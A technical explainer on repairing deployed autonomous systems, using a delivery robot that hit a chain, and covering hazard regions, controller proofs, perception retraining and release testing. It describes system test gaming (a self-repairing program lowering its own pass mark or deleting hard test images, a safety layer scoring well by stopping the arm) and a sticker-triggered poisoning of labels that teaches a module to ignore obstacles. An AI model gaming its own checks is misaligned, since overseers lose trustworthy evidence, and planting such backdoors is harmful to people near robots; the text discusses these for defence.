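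The controller gives each action a probability and takes the most likely one. If a state has M safe actions, the method requires their combined probability to exceed M/(M + 1). With three safe actions, the total must exceed ¾, so at least one safe action has a probability above ¼ and every unsafe action has a probability below ¼. The most likely action is therefore safe. The rule also rejects some safe controllers.

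Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a game in which a player crosses a small grid without falling into holes. They trained controllers on one layout, retrained them on another, and then returned them to the first. With all three retraining methods, the controllers mastered the new layout in each of ten trials, but their results on the old layout differed by method.

| Method of retraining | States near danger where the controller chose safely | Runs without a fall |
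|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% |
| Fixed range for each weight | 100% | 100% |

The guarantee covers only the old task, and for the delivery robot, avoiding the chain is part of the new one. The method could show that learning to avoid the chain will not make the robot hit a bollard it used to avoid, but it could not show that the robot will avoid the chain. The permitted ranges may not even contain a controller that avoids it.

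The proof also requires a finite list of states, and its labels reflect only the next step. Driving towards a bollard too fast to stop would count as safe until the final step before the collision, unless the rule's author had allowed for speed.

### Checking the risk while the system runs

In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) consider a system that has left its operational domain (the "ODD" of the title) and cannot wait for a redesign. Their example is a simulated autonomous ship. They divide its surroundings into situations, such as few other vessels nearby but a short time to collision. A table gives the probability of moving from each situation to every other one, or to a failure, and the system updates these probabilities as it travels.

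A program then uses probabilistic model checking to calculate the probability of a failure within the next 50 situations. If the probability is too high, the program finds the most dangerous situation and changes the model so that the ship goes no further once it reaches that situation. The program repeats this until the risk is acceptable or it has blocked four situations. In practice, blocking a situation meant a crash stop.

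With a fixed controller, the ship broke at least one safety requirement in all 20 variants that Vázquez and colleagues tried. The adaptive method met the requirements in 14 of them. But the requirements were very weak. The probability of having too little time to react had to be below 99%, and the probability of a near collision below 95%. A ship with a 94% chance of a near collision would pass, which means about one near collision in every 18 situations.

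The model also assumes that a stopped ship's situation never changes, so its risk from then on is zero by definition, although another vessel could still run into it. The same calculation could enforce much stricter limits, but the experiment does not show that the ship could meet them.

### What the proofs take for granted

Lv and colleagues state that their method does not deal with uncertain perception, errors in the motion model or noisy state estimates, and any of these may be what failed. Before the collision in the car park, the robot's description contained no chain, so there was no new unsafe set and nothing to repair. A certificate for the controller would have met all its conditions while the robot drove into the chain. After the collision, the robot can prove that its controller will avoid this chain in this place, but the proof does not cover any other chain that its perception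 module misses.

Errors in position and motion are easier to handle because engineers can put limits on them. In the lane example, the repaired controller stops the robot at 5 metres and the unsafe stretch begins at 6. The robot will reach the edge of the unsafe stretch if its estimate of its position is always 1 metre too low, or if wet brakes carry it half a metre too far on every step. The certificate still meets its three conditions in both cases, because those conditions refer to the model and not to the actual robot.

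When such an error has a known limit, Lv and colleagues suggest enlarging the unsafe set or requiring larger margins in the proof. The limit has to come from measurements that still apply, so a robot that has just lost track of its position cannot rely on measurements from last month. Enlarging the unsafe set also does not help with an obstacle that the robot has missed entirely, because the set does not include that obstacle.

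The other methods have similar weak points. Kresse and colleagues' method depends on a calculation that includes every motion the real system could make. Anisimov and colleagues' method depends on correct labels, and Vázquez and colleagues' depends on the ship detecting other vessels, classifying them and estimating their distance. All of these experiments were simulations, so they do not show how often the assumptions would fail on a street or at sea.

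The robot can test one assumption as it drives by comparing the position the model predicts after each step with the position measured by a separate sensor. If the difference exceeds the limit used in the proof, the proof no longer applies and the robot should go to a safe waiting place.

### Which controller repairs could run unattended

A newly calculated controller is still a Type III adaptation in Diemert and Weber's scheme. However, a proof of safety is much stronger evidence than the simulations in their water-heater example, and a program can check the proof without a person.

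| Repair | Could it take effect without human review? |
|---|---|
| New certificate for the same controller | Yes, since the robot's behaviour does not change; it may enter the area again only once the proof passes |
| Local change to the controller, with a certificate or full verification | Yes, under the conditions below |
| Retraining within fixed ranges for the weights | Only with a second proof that covers the new obstacle |
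| Stopping in situations with a high calculated risk | Yes as a temporary measure, if the system has a safe place to stop and the limits are strict |
| Search and retraining without a proof | No |

For a local change to the controller, the operator should require the following:

- **The obstacle is real and its position is known.** A bumper contact or a second sensor has confirmed it, and the unsafe set includes the measured position error.
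- **The model of motion is current.** Recent predictions have stayed within the error limit that the proof uses.
- **A separate program has checked the proof.** A fault in the repair program could otherwise produce both a bad controller and a false certificate.
- **The robot is outside the box.** Lv and colleagues' proof covers only runs that begin in approved starting states outside it. A robot touching the chain has to back away under other rules before it switches.
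- **The boxes are separate.** The proof assumes that the robot cannot pass from one repaired box to another in a single step. If two obstacles are close together, the method has to treat them as one and repair the area again.
- **The hazard region stays in force.** If the repair fails or runs out of time, the area remains closed and the robot keeps its old controller elsewhere.

These conditions protect only against dangers that somebody has included in the unsafe set. A controller could meet all the conditions and still brake so sharply near the chain that a cyclist behind runs into the robot. Engineers therefore need to set limits on braking and turning in advance, and the repair program must not be able to change them.

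A robot with a separate path planner may be able to avoid most of this work. If engineers can prove before deployment that its controller stays within 10 centimetres of any path the planner may give it, they can add 10 centimetres to the margin of every hazard region. The controller then needs no change when a new region is added. Proofs made in service are most useful for learned controllers that choose their own route, because no such guarantee is available for them in advance.

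## Retraining the perception module

Hazard regions and controller proofs protect the robot only from known dangers. Detecting chains wherever they hang requires changing its perception module.

To train a network, a program feeds it an image, compares the output with a label that gives the correct answer, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for many images. Retraining usually starts from the deployed model's weights and adds the failure to the training data. Retraining has five steps: collect failures, obtain correct labels, mix in old data, train all or some of the weights, and recalibrate the module's confidence. Software can do all five without a person, but the last three treat the labels as correct, so a labelling mistake can pass through them unnoticed.

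### Collecting failures

Suppose the robot saved 40 images in the seconds before it hit the chain. They all show the same chain, on one evening, against one background. A network trained on them may learn that this entrance is blocked without learning that chains are obstacles. In that case, marking the entrance as a hazard region would have the same effect and take less time and fewer resources.

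Other robots can supply more images, but they save only the failures they detect. A robot that happens to turn away just before reaching a chain records no collision, even if it never detected the chain. Engineers can fill the gap by staging scenes, and a technician could photograph a rope, a cable and a few chains in several car parks in a day. A managing system working alone would have to rely on simulated images, which help only if the simulator draws a thin chain the way the camera would record it.

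### Obtaining correct labels

A person can mark the chain in each image, which is slow but fairly reliable. A faster method is to have the module label its own images. A program keeps the module's most confident outputs, known as pseudo-labels, and trains the module on them as if they were correct. This can work when the module is mostly right and conditions have changed a little, for example in light haze. It fails for the chain because the module labels the entrance "open ground", and training on that label reinforces the mistake.

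*FIND* (Li, Hu and Duan, 2026) tested self-labelling on a detector that finds road users in lidar data. The method runs two copies of the detector. One copy receives lidar points from which a filter has removed the features that vary most between settings, and its output becomes the labels. The other receives a disturbed version of the same points and learns to match those labels. The filter works only inside the boxes where the detector has already predicted an object, so *FIND* also tested the method with deliberately corrupted boxes. Results were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed objects and false ones. Adding 10% false boxes, which gives the method some bad data, lowered the score by 0.4 points, and so did shifting the boxes slightly. Removing 10% of the boxes lowered it by 2.6 points, because the method has nothing to learn from when an object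 is missed.

A different sensor can supply a better label. When the bumper touches the chain, the robot records an obstacle at that position. It can then use its recent movement to calculate where that point was in each earlier image and label it. This label doesn't depend on the perception module, but it marks only one point on the chain, and an error in the robot's estimated position could put the mark on the ground behind the chain.

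Somebody could also plant false labels. A prankster who nudges the bumper whenever a robot passes a blue bin would teach the fleet that the pavement beside blue bins is blocked. It is more dangerous to label obstacles as open ground. If someone adds images of bollards that carry a certain sticker and labels them this way, the module may learn to ignore anything with that sticker and still pass every ordinary test. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions, warns that training data from unvetted sources exposes such robots to this kind of tampering. A person checking the labels might notice that the ones near blue bins are wrong, but would probably miss the sticker attack without knowing what to look for.

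### Mixing in old data

The module uses the same weights to detect chains, kerbs and children, so training it only on chains can make it worse at detecting the others. Ordinary retraining also caused this problem, known as forgetting, in Anisimov and colleagues' grid-game controllers.

The usual defence is to replay old images alongside the new ones. If a program adds 40 chain images to a million old ones and draws batches of 100 at random, a chain appears in about one batch in 250, and the module may barely change. If the program makes every tenth image a chain, it repeats each of the 40 every four batches, and the module may memorise them. Someone has to choose a proportion between those extremes and test the result on chains that were not in the training data, which is impossible when only one chain is on record.

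Even a successful mixture can produce negative flips, which are cases that the deployed model handled correctly and the updated model gets wrong. Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 500 of 10,000 test images. Retraining corrects 200 of those but introduces errors on 150 others, so accuracy rises from 95% to 95.5%. A program that compares only overall accuracy would approve the update, but whether it should depends on what the 150 images show. If they show litter that the robot now stops for, the update is probably an improvement, but not if they show children stepping out from behind parked cars.

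### Training all or some of the weights

A program can limit forgetting by training only the last layers of the network and freezing the rest. This is quicker than training every layer, and the early layers keep detecting the edges and shapes that the module uses to recognize every other object. But many networks shrink the image as it passes through their early layers, and a chain one or two pixels wide may disappear there. The last layers can't recover it. Training all the weights could teach the early layers to preserve the chain, but it might also change how the module handles everything else.

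The choice therefore depends on where the network loses information about the chain. A program can investigate this by training a small test network on each layer's output and checking whether the test network can tell images with chains from images without them. This again requires correctly labelled images of many different chains.

### Recalibrating confidence

If a module is well calibrated, about 80% of the detections it makes with 80% confidence are right. Retraining can upset this calibration, and a common remedy is to divide the network's raw scores by a single number. For example, a raw score of 4 corresponds to 98% confidence, and halving it to 2 lowers the confidence to 88%. A program chooses the number by comparing confidence with accuracy on labelled images. If the module supplied those labels itself, it will appear to be right every time, and the program will raise the module's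 confidence further.

The path planner may also depend on the old module's mistakes. Suppose the old module placed obstacles 20 centimetres too close to the robot, and engineers trimmed the planner's margin by 20 centimetres so that the robot could still fit through gates. A retrained module that places obstacles correctly would score better in tests but would let the robot pass 20 centimetres closer to pedestrians. Tests of the module alone would miss this, so testing has to include the actual planner, at least in simulation.

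### Adjusting the module while it runs

Run-time adaptation carries out the five steps in a fraction of a second. The system changes a few weights after each image, without labels, so that the module adjusts to fog, glare or a noisy camera. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to networks that handle both perception and planning.

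Many such methods adjust the module's weights to make it more confident. Suppose the module gives a 10% probability that something blocks the car-park entrance. Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, so the easiest way to reduce it is to push the 10% towards zero, which makes the module surer that the entrance is open. Because confidence does not guarantee correctness, Fang and colleagues add a second signal. The system compares the car's current position with the position the network had predicted. It keeps a change only if the changed network would have predicted the position more accurately, and it holds each weight close to its recent average.

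In tests of six networks on recorded drives with heavy artificial noise added to the images, adaptation recovered an average of 30% of the safety lost to the noise, measured by how often the planned paths led to collisions. In one network, UniAD, the noise raised the collision rate from 0.29% to 0.95%, and adaptation lowered it to 0.72%. Each adjustment took 20 milliseconds on average and changed about 0.01% of the weights, based on the paper's parameter counts. The abstract gives 0.11%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

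UniAD recovered 35% of the lost safety with both signals, although some individual scenes still got worse. It recovered 19% with the confidence signal alone. With the position signal alone, its planned paths became more accurate but led to slightly more collisions than with no adaptation.

The position signal may also have been more informative in these tests than it would be in service. The networks did not control the recorded car, so its movements showed how another driver had handled the scene. A robot that drives itself mostly goes where its own planner sends it, so at the car park its movement would match its prediction until the bumper touched the chain. When Fang and colleagues let five networks drive in a simulator, on ten routes each, adaptation reduced collisions for three and made no difference for two. Where they had tried several settings, they reported the one with the best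 driving score, so this result may overstate the benefit.

Other results are mixed. *Continual Adaptation* (2025) adapted a camera-based detector to changing conditions in a simulated driving dataset and scored 39.5%, against 39.0% for an earlier method. In one of Li and colleagues' hardest lidar tests, two earlier methods scored 13.4 and 13.3 on one type of sensor fault, while the detector with no adaptation scored 14.2.

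Fang and colleagues reset the weights at the end of every recorded scene, which stops errors from building up over weeks. Adaptation used this way is temporary, so it is not a repair. A robot that kept the adapted weights could make a lasting change after every image, far too often for anyone to test each version.

### Editing a few weights

An engineer who knows exactly which cases a network gets wrong can try to correct just those. *PRUNE* (2025) divides neural network repairs into retraining, changing selected weights, and adding a small extra network as a patch. The 2025 and 2026 editing experiments described here used text, medical decisions and handwritten digits, not driving or robot perception.

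*WARP* (2026) edits one layer of a text classifier. It approximates the effect of each weight change as linear, then searches for a change that corrects a list of errors and preserves a second list of correct answers. Each case on either list adds a condition that the same weights must meet, so as the lists grow, there may be no change that meets them all.

The best results come from *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), in which a language model edited the weights of networks that contained planted flaws. It removed all 16 flaws, and a search of about 20 million further requests per repair found no newly broken decisions for 12 of the 16. A scripted method that took the identity of the broken rule as input repaired every network but spoiled correct decisions in 6 of 18, including more than 5,000 in one network. Some edits also used very large weights,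 and every edit that wrote a weight of 100,000 or more failed when the network ran in 16-bit arithmetic. Robots often use 16-bit arithmetic to save time and power, so an edit can pass its tests in the data centre and fail on the robot.

The effect of a repair also depends on which layer it changes. *DeepProv* (2025) repaired a digit-reading network that subtly altered images could fool. Under one type of attack, repairing the first layer raised accuracy from 13% to 67% and lowered accuracy on normal images by about one point. Repairing the next layer raised accuracy under attack to only 36% and lowered accuracy on normal images from 97.7% to 87.5%.

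For a delivery robot, the list is hard to make. A flaw in a medical rule can affect a set of requests that someone can describe exactly. But the 40 images of the chain are 40 separate inputs, and an image of the same chain from half a metre to the left is another, so an edit that corrects all 40 might not work the next time the robot approaches the chain. A patch that could only add obstacles to the module's output would be easier to defend, because it could never hide an obstacle that the old module had detected. However, it could still make the robot brake for a shadow in the middle of a crossing.

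### Full retraining

Full retraining can change every weight, and it is the only one of the three scales at which the module can thoroughly learn a new kind of object. It also needs the most labelled data. In lidar tests, Li and colleagues showed how much correct labels help. They moved a detector trained on one driving dataset, nuScenes, to another, KITTI, which came from a different place and a different lidar, and compared three options by average precision.

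| Road user | No adaptation | Adaptation with the detector's own labels | Full training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 13.8 | 54.7 | 73.5 |
| Pedestrians | 27.8 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Cyclists | 8.4 | 19.3 | 60.3 |

Self-labelling closed about two-thirds of the gap for cars and most of it for pedestrians, but only a fifth for cyclists. The detector initially scored 8.4 on cyclists, so it probably found too few of them to learn from. A second detector, trained on Waymo's data, started at 38.3 on cyclists and closed 63% of its gap. Self-labelling seems to work best on objects that the module already detects fairly well, and the module detects the chain very poorly, if at all.

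### Asking an expert

A robot that can't label its own failures could ask for help when it would learn the most. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) describes SAGE, a system that hands control to an expert when it calculates that it is near its limits, then learns from what the expert does.

SAGE uses a set of networks to predict what will happen next. From their predictions it calculates a risk score, F = βc + (1 − β)σ, where c is the predicted probability of a safety violation, σ is the uncertainty of the predictions, and β sets the balance between them. The expert takes over when F exceeds a threshold, which drops when recent predictions have been poor. Suppose F is 0.4. On a familiar street the threshold might be 0.66, so the robot carries on. On a street where its predictions keep failing, the threshold might fall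 to 0.34, so the expert takes over. SAGE stores the expert's actions and imitates them, giving more weight to those it estimates were better than its own.

In 100 simulated scenarios based on Waymo recordings, with other vehicles behaving dangerously, SAGE collided in 13.2%, compared with 43.8% for a standard learning method. Hu and colleagues also tested SAGE on a real wheeled robot, 20 times on each of four indoor courses. The robot reached the goal in all 80 runs, while another method that learns from human corrections reached it in 70.

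In the Waymo scenarios, the "expert" was another trained driving program rather than a person, and that program has blind spots of its own. SAGE also retrains only the part that chooses actions, not perception. Its risk score comes from the robot's description of its surroundings. With no chain in that description, the predicted risk at the car park would stay low and the robot would not call anyone. Hu and colleagues warn that the score may be unreliable when perception is badly degraded. The bumper is a more dependable trigger here. After one contact, the robot could send the 40 images to a person, who could label them in a few minutes.

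### Keeping the weights in a certified region

Retraining can make a perception module forget its old task, even when the new labels are better. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to prevent this by working out in advance how far the weights can move before performance on the old task could fall below a stated limit.

Let w₀ be the present weights, and let E(w) be the average error that a network with weights w would make on the old task. A region T of possible weights is safe for an error limit δ if:

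- T contains w₀ and is connected, meaning that it is all one piece;
- E(w) ≤ δ for every w in T.

Once engineers have such a region T, they can use any training algorithm and any data. If the proposed weights fall outside T, the method projects them onto it, replacing them with the nearest weights inside. The guarantee holds even if someone has poisoned the new data, because the limit on old errors applies everywhere in T.

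For example, suppose a module with two weights scores each object from 0 to 1 on how much upright surface it has (a) and how sharp its edges are (b). It reports an obstacle if w₁a + w₂b − 1 is above zero, and its current weights are w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5. The old task is to classify a bollard, a tuft of grass and a shadow, and retraining must keep all three classifications correct. One safe region is the box in which w₁ is between 1.2 and 3 and w₂ is between 0.2 and 0.8. Retraining on the chain would change the weights to w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 1.1. The second weight is too high, so projection reduces it to 0.8.

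| Object (a, b) | Correct answer | Score with present weights (2, 0.5) | Score with proposed weights (1.5, 1.1) | Score after projection (1.5, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bollard (1, 0) | Obstacle | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Grass (0.3, 0) | Clear | −0.40 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| Shadow (0, 1) | Clear | −0.50 | **0.10 (wrong)** | −0.20 |
| Chain (0.1, 0.9) | Obstacle | **−0.35 (wrong)** | 0.14 | **−0.13 (wrong)** |

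With the proposed weights, the module detects the chain but misclassifies the shadow as an obstacle. After projection, it classifies the shadow correctly but misses the chain again. The box contains weights that get all four right, such as 3 and 0.8, and further training inside it might find them, but the guarantee does not ensure that it will.

A real network has millions of weights, too many to check every combination. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead give each weight a range, as Anisimov and colleagues do for controllers. They then calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest outputs that any combination within those ranges could produce. They count an image as correctly classified only if the right answer scores highest even in the worst case. An optimisation program widens the ranges as far as the error limit allows, and a final calculation certifies the result.

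The definition refers to average error over everything the old task could produce, but engineers have only a finite number of test images. The method therefore requires a lower error rate on the test set than the maximum rate it guarantees, δ. With N images and a permitted probability β that the guarantee is wrong, the worst-case error rate on the test set must be no more than δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N). To guarantee 95% accuracy with 99% confidence, the network needs a worst-case accuracy of 99.8% on 1,000 images, or 96.5% on 10,000. The images must be independent random samples of the old task, so 40 frames from one approach to one chain do not count as 40 independent samples. They should also be different from the images used to set the size of the region.

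### What the certified region achieved

In the image tests, networks learned handwritten digits two at a time, then photographs of animals and vehicles two classes at a time. Their accuracy was broadly competitive with that of methods that offer no guarantee. On the photographs, every method performed poorly when the network had to choose among all the classes it had been trained on so far.

The guarantee also limits what a network can learn. In the digit experiments, a network that had learned one pair of digits reached only 20% accuracy on a second pair when it had to stay within its region. Freezing the weights that mattered most for the first pair raised this to 39%. Accuracy reached 73% when the researchers calculated the region using sample images of the second pair to decide which weights most needed room to change. A robot that has just discovered a new fault can take that fault into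 account when calculating its region, but only if it has enough correctly labelled examples.

For text, the researchers left several language models unchanged and retrained a single layer on top of each. They adapted a hate-speech classifier from one dataset to five others, and a sentiment classifier from English to other languages. Accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than with a standard method that offers no guarantee, and sometimes equal or higher. The guaranteed minimum accuracy on the original data was often substantial.

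These single-layer tests avoid the method's main weakness. The calculated output ranges widen with each layer, so in a deep network the weights in the early layers may barely be able to change. If the chain disappears in those layers, the region probably contains no weights that would detect it. Repeated repairs can make this worse, because new weights must lie in the regions for all earlier tasks, and the overlap between those regions can only shrink.

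The guarantee also covers only average performance, so it doesn't rule out negative flips. If wheelchair users appear in 1% of the old images, an updated module could miss every one of them and still meet a 5% error limit. Engineers who anticipated this problem could set a separate limit for wheelchair users if they had enough images of them. The guarantee doesn't cover objects missing from the old test set.

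The guarantee does not ensure that an update fixes the new fault. The current weights are always inside the region, so an update that changes nothing also meets the guarantee. The robot could install a certified update and hit the same chain the next evening.

### Why approval is harder than for a hazard region

A program can check a hazard region from the map alone. A controller is harder to check, but engineers can at least state the danger exactly, for example as any position between 6 and 7 metres. Nobody can write a formula that identifies every image containing a chain, so there is no exact claim to prove. All the evidence that the new module detects chains has to come from examples, with labels from outside the module.

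Retraining mistakes are also harder to notice than a bad hazard region, which shows up in the logs as detours and late deliveries. If a retrained module stops detecting a type of obstacle, it marks the ground as clear, and the logs look normal until a robot hits one. By then the whole fleet may be running the same weights.

Without a person, the robot and the data centre can still save the images, use the bumper contact to propose labels, search the fleet's recordings for similar scenes, train several candidates within a certified region and discard those that fail. They can do this overnight while a hazard region keeps robots away from the entrance. A person should check the labels and approve the new version before it controls a robot.

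Temporary adaptation is easier to allow, provided the weights reset after each trip and an independent safety monitor covers every hazard the adapted module might miss. The delivery robot has no monitor that can detect a thin chain before impact, so it should not adapt its obstacle detection this way.

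## Testing, installing and undoing a repair

After a night of retraining, the data centre has a perception module that no robot has yet used on a street. Before that module replaces the deployed model, the operator needs answers to three questions:

- Does it fix the fault? The test needs chains that were absent from the training data, in other car parks and other light.
- Is it worse at anything? The test has to compare the two versions case by case, because overall accuracy can rise while some cases get worse.
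- Does the whole robot still drive safely? The test has to run the new module with the real path planner and controller, which may depend on the old module's mistakes.

Somebody has to set a pass mark for each answer beforehand. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, describe how engineers do this under ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard. The engineers first set an acceptance criterion, such as at most one dangerous event in a given distance, and then a validation target, such as a number of test hours with no dangerous behaviour. For the chain, the criterion might be at most one collision in 10,000 approaches, and the target 30,000 approaches without a collision.

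Another common criterion is that the vehicle should crash less often than human drivers do on average. Nouri and colleagues cite the objection that such an average can hide a shift of risk from one group of road users to another. For example, a repair that prevented ten minor crashes but injured one more cyclist could meet this criterion.

The test also has to measure whether the robot does its job, because a robot can avoid accidents by not moving. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer for simulated robot arms that removed 98 to 100% of safety violations on five of six tasks, mainly by stopping the arm. The researchers had put a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace, and a programming error made the layer check a position that the arm never occupied. Their test counted violations but not completed tasks, so both mistakes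 improved the score.

### Updates that predicted better and drove worse

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Drive*, tested whether updates to a path planner improve on the deployed version. Their benchmark, ContinualDrive, uses nuPlan, a public collection of drives recorded in real traffic. They tested two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, which turn a map, a route and a list of nearby road users into a trajectory. They updated each planner seven times, each time with a different group of scenarios, such as following another car, waiting for pedestrians or standing still. The group names only loosely describe the data, since in five of the seven groups fewer than 5% of the training samples belong to the named scenario type.

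They compared four ways of updating:

- retraining all the weights;
- training only adapters, which are small added layers with less than 2% of the planner's weights;
- training adapters while replaying 512 stored examples from each earlier group;
- training adapters with projection, which removes the part of each weight change that would most affect earlier groups.

Each method ran three times on each planner, for a total of 24 core runs. Two of the three runs used the same order of groups with different random seeds, and the third reversed the order.

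The researchers scored every final version in two ways. On recorded data, they measured the average distance between the planner's trajectory and the recorded driver's path at 5,120 moments. In simulation, the planner drove for 20 seconds in each of 56 scenarios, eight per group, and received a driving score from 0 to 1. It passed a scenario if it caused no collision, stayed on the road in the right direction and made enough progress. The table gives the results of the first run of each method, after all seven updates.

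| Planner and method | Prediction error (metres) | Driving score | Passes lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PlanTF, deployed** | 3.56 | 0.528 | (passed 32 of 56) |
| All weights | 5.49 | 0.258 | 19 / 4 |
| Adapters | 4.84 | 0.378 | 12 / 4 |
| Adapters and replay | 3.03 | 0.454 | 9 / 5 |
| Adapters and projection | 4.21 | 0.406 | 9 / 3 |
| **Diffusion Planner, deployed** | 2.98 | 0.823 | (passed 48 of 56) |
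| All weights | 8.37 | 0.538 | 14 / 3 |
| Adapters | 11.17 | 0.318 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters and replay | 3.84 | 0.828 | 1 / 2 |
| Adapters and projection | 3.91 | 0.832 | 1 / 3 |

With replay, PlanTF came half a metre closer to the recorded driver's path than the deployed version did, but its driving score fell. Although that fall is within the margin of error for a single run, the driving score was worse than the deployed version's in all 12 PlanTF runs. Prediction error improved in 6 of them, so a release test based on it would have approved six updates that lowered the driving score. Across the 12 runs, the updated planners failed 146 (38%) of the scenarios that the deployed planner had passed, and passed 56 that it had failed.

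The two scores can disagree because a recording stays the same whatever the planner does. In simulation, a plan that drifts slightly towards the kerb leaves the car nearer the kerb at the next step, perhaps where no recorded driver ever was. Prediction error can also be too pessimistic. One PlanTF update increased the error on the other groups by about 1.6 metres, yet the planner then passed 13 more of their scenarios and failed none that it had passed before. Li and colleagues recommend basing release decisions on simulated driving and using prediction error only to detect a collapse. Prediction error detected all four of Diffusion Planner's collapses.

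In the core runs, no method measurably improved on the deployed planner, but a test on 56 scenarios can detect only large changes. For an 80% chance of detecting a change, the driving score had to move by about 0.17 for PlanTF or 0.14 for Diffusion Planner. The researchers therefore retested the first runs on 630 scenarios. All eight final versions scored below the deployed planner, including the two Diffusion Planner versions that had looked slightly better (0.820 and 0.829, against 0.851). Training on all seven groups at once recovered much of the loss but did not beat the deployed planners' driving scores. In a separate set of 18 runs with another kind of small added layer, several versions scored higher than the deployed planner, but by at most 0.022, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

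Replaying old data had the clearest benefit. Diffusion Planner's driving score fell to 0.318 with adapters alone and stayed at 0.828 with replay. Most of the damage came from a single update, on the standing-still group, which added about 8 metres to the prediction error on the other six groups. Replay prevented almost 99% of that increase. But when the standing-still group came first, there were no stored examples to replay, and the planner collapsed with either method. The next update largely reversed the collapse, so the final scores with that update order were almost equal, at 0.776 and 0.786. A company that released each update but tested only the last version would have missed the dangerous one.

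The repaired version also has to be compared with the version in service. Researchers often measure forgetting from just after a model has learned a task. By that measure, PlanTF's driving score had fallen by only 0.007 on average, but it was 0.135 below the deployed planner's, because most of the loss occurred while the planner was learning each group. An average can also hide changes in individual scenarios. After learning the earlier groups, the PlanTF runs lost 116 passes on them and gained 117. Some of these changes are due to chance, since pairs of runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. An operator who counts negative flips should first measure how many occur between two versions that differ only in seed.

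Li and colleagues kept an eighth group, high-speed driving, out of the updates. Diffusion Planner with replay lost little performance on the seven groups it trained on, but its prediction error on high-speed driving rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. More than half of that rise was present after the first update, and a change in how the researchers averaged the weights may explain part of it. A delivery company could likewise keep one group, such as snowy pavements, out of its updates.

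ContinualDrive tests only path planners, so its figures do not apply to perception. The updates used re-sorted nuPlan recordings, with no data from a working fleet, and the researchers had trained the "deployed" version of PlanTF themselves. Each update also added a group of scenarios, whereas a repair targets one known fault. A targeted repair might do better, but the benchmark results are a good reason to require evidence from the complete driving system before assuming that it does.

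### How many trials are enough

Suppose the new module misses a chain with probability p on each approach. The chance of n independent approaches without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the test produces no misses, the operator can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that makes this chance less than 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the failure rate is probably below 3/n after n independent trials with no failures.

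The operator therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a miss to show that the module misses fewer than one chain in 10,000, or about 47,000 trials if the test plan allows one miss. If each robot in a fleet of 100 met one chain per week, 30,000 trials would take almost six years. Simulation is much faster, but it can show that the failure rate is this low only for chains as the simulator draws them.

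The trials also have to be independent, so forty car parks with different chains, backgrounds and weather would be better evidence than 40,000 images of one entrance.

Small tests are even worse at finding new faults. In two ContinualDrive results, an updated planner gained two passes and lost none. This is weak evidence of improvement, because if each changed result were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, two changes would both be gains or both be losses half the time.

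A system that keeps repairing itself also goes through its release test many times, so the risk of a harmful update passing accumulates. Suppose each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing. Over 40 harmful updates, the chance of stopping them all is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, which leaves an 87% chance that at least one gets through. If one update in ten is harmful, a company that releases weekly reaches 40 harmful updates in under eight years, and one that releases daily reaches 40 in just over a year. To keep the total risk over 40 harmful updates at 5%, each one's chance of passing must be about 0.13%, or 1 in 780.

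### Reused tests and altered tests

Trying many candidates on one test has a similar effect. If the data centre trains 20 harmful candidates for the same repair, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The data centre would then release that harmful candidate with a certificate.

Reusing test images does more damage if the results influence training. A program that adds every failed test image to its training data will pass on those images next time, whether or not it detects chains elsewhere. Even without copying images, it can try changes until the score rises, which fits the module to the quirks of one collection. The operator can slow this down by limiting the number of attempts, returning only a pass or fail, and replacing the test images regularly. Each time Qin and colleagues compared two versions, they ran 30 new simulated attempts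 with each.

The managing system must also have no way to change its own test, because it could weaken the test by accident. A program that searches for any way to get a candidate through may lower the pass mark instead of improving the training. A routine that tidies the test data by deleting unclear images would probably delete the images of thin chains first. The images, their labels, the pass mark and the scoring program therefore belong on a separate computer, where the managing system can submit candidates but cannot change any files.

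People can still make mistakes on that separate computer, so they should check the test itself. They can submit one version they know is good and another they have deliberately damaged. Qin and colleagues note that checking one known good movement would have exposed their misplaced forbidden zone.

### Robots that accepted or rejected their own updates

A few experiments have let a program decide whether to release a new version. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, built Robo-COP, a robot arm that retrains itself on its own attempts at a task. When a new version is ready, the robot tries it first and, if that fails, falls back on the old version or a scripted movement. After a set number of attempts, the program adopts the new version only if the targeted skills have improved, overall success has not dropped too far, and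 the skills gained in earlier updates remain.

In simulation, the program rejected 5 of 12 candidates. The robot then succeeded in 73.8% of test attempts, averaged over ten tasks. A robot that retrained on a fixed schedule and installed every version succeeded in 65.8%, barely better than the 64.8% for a robot that never retrained. Better timing also contributed to Robo-COP's lead over the fixed schedule, because it retrained only when its data seemed to justify it.

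On a real arm, one update raised successes from 7 to 14 out of 20 attempts. The program rejected an update on another task and did not retrain on a third. When the researchers forced an update on the third task and skipped the check, success fell from 40% to 20%. The samples are small, and the method works because a failed grasp does little harm. A delivery robot cannot safely test a new pedestrian-detection module this way.

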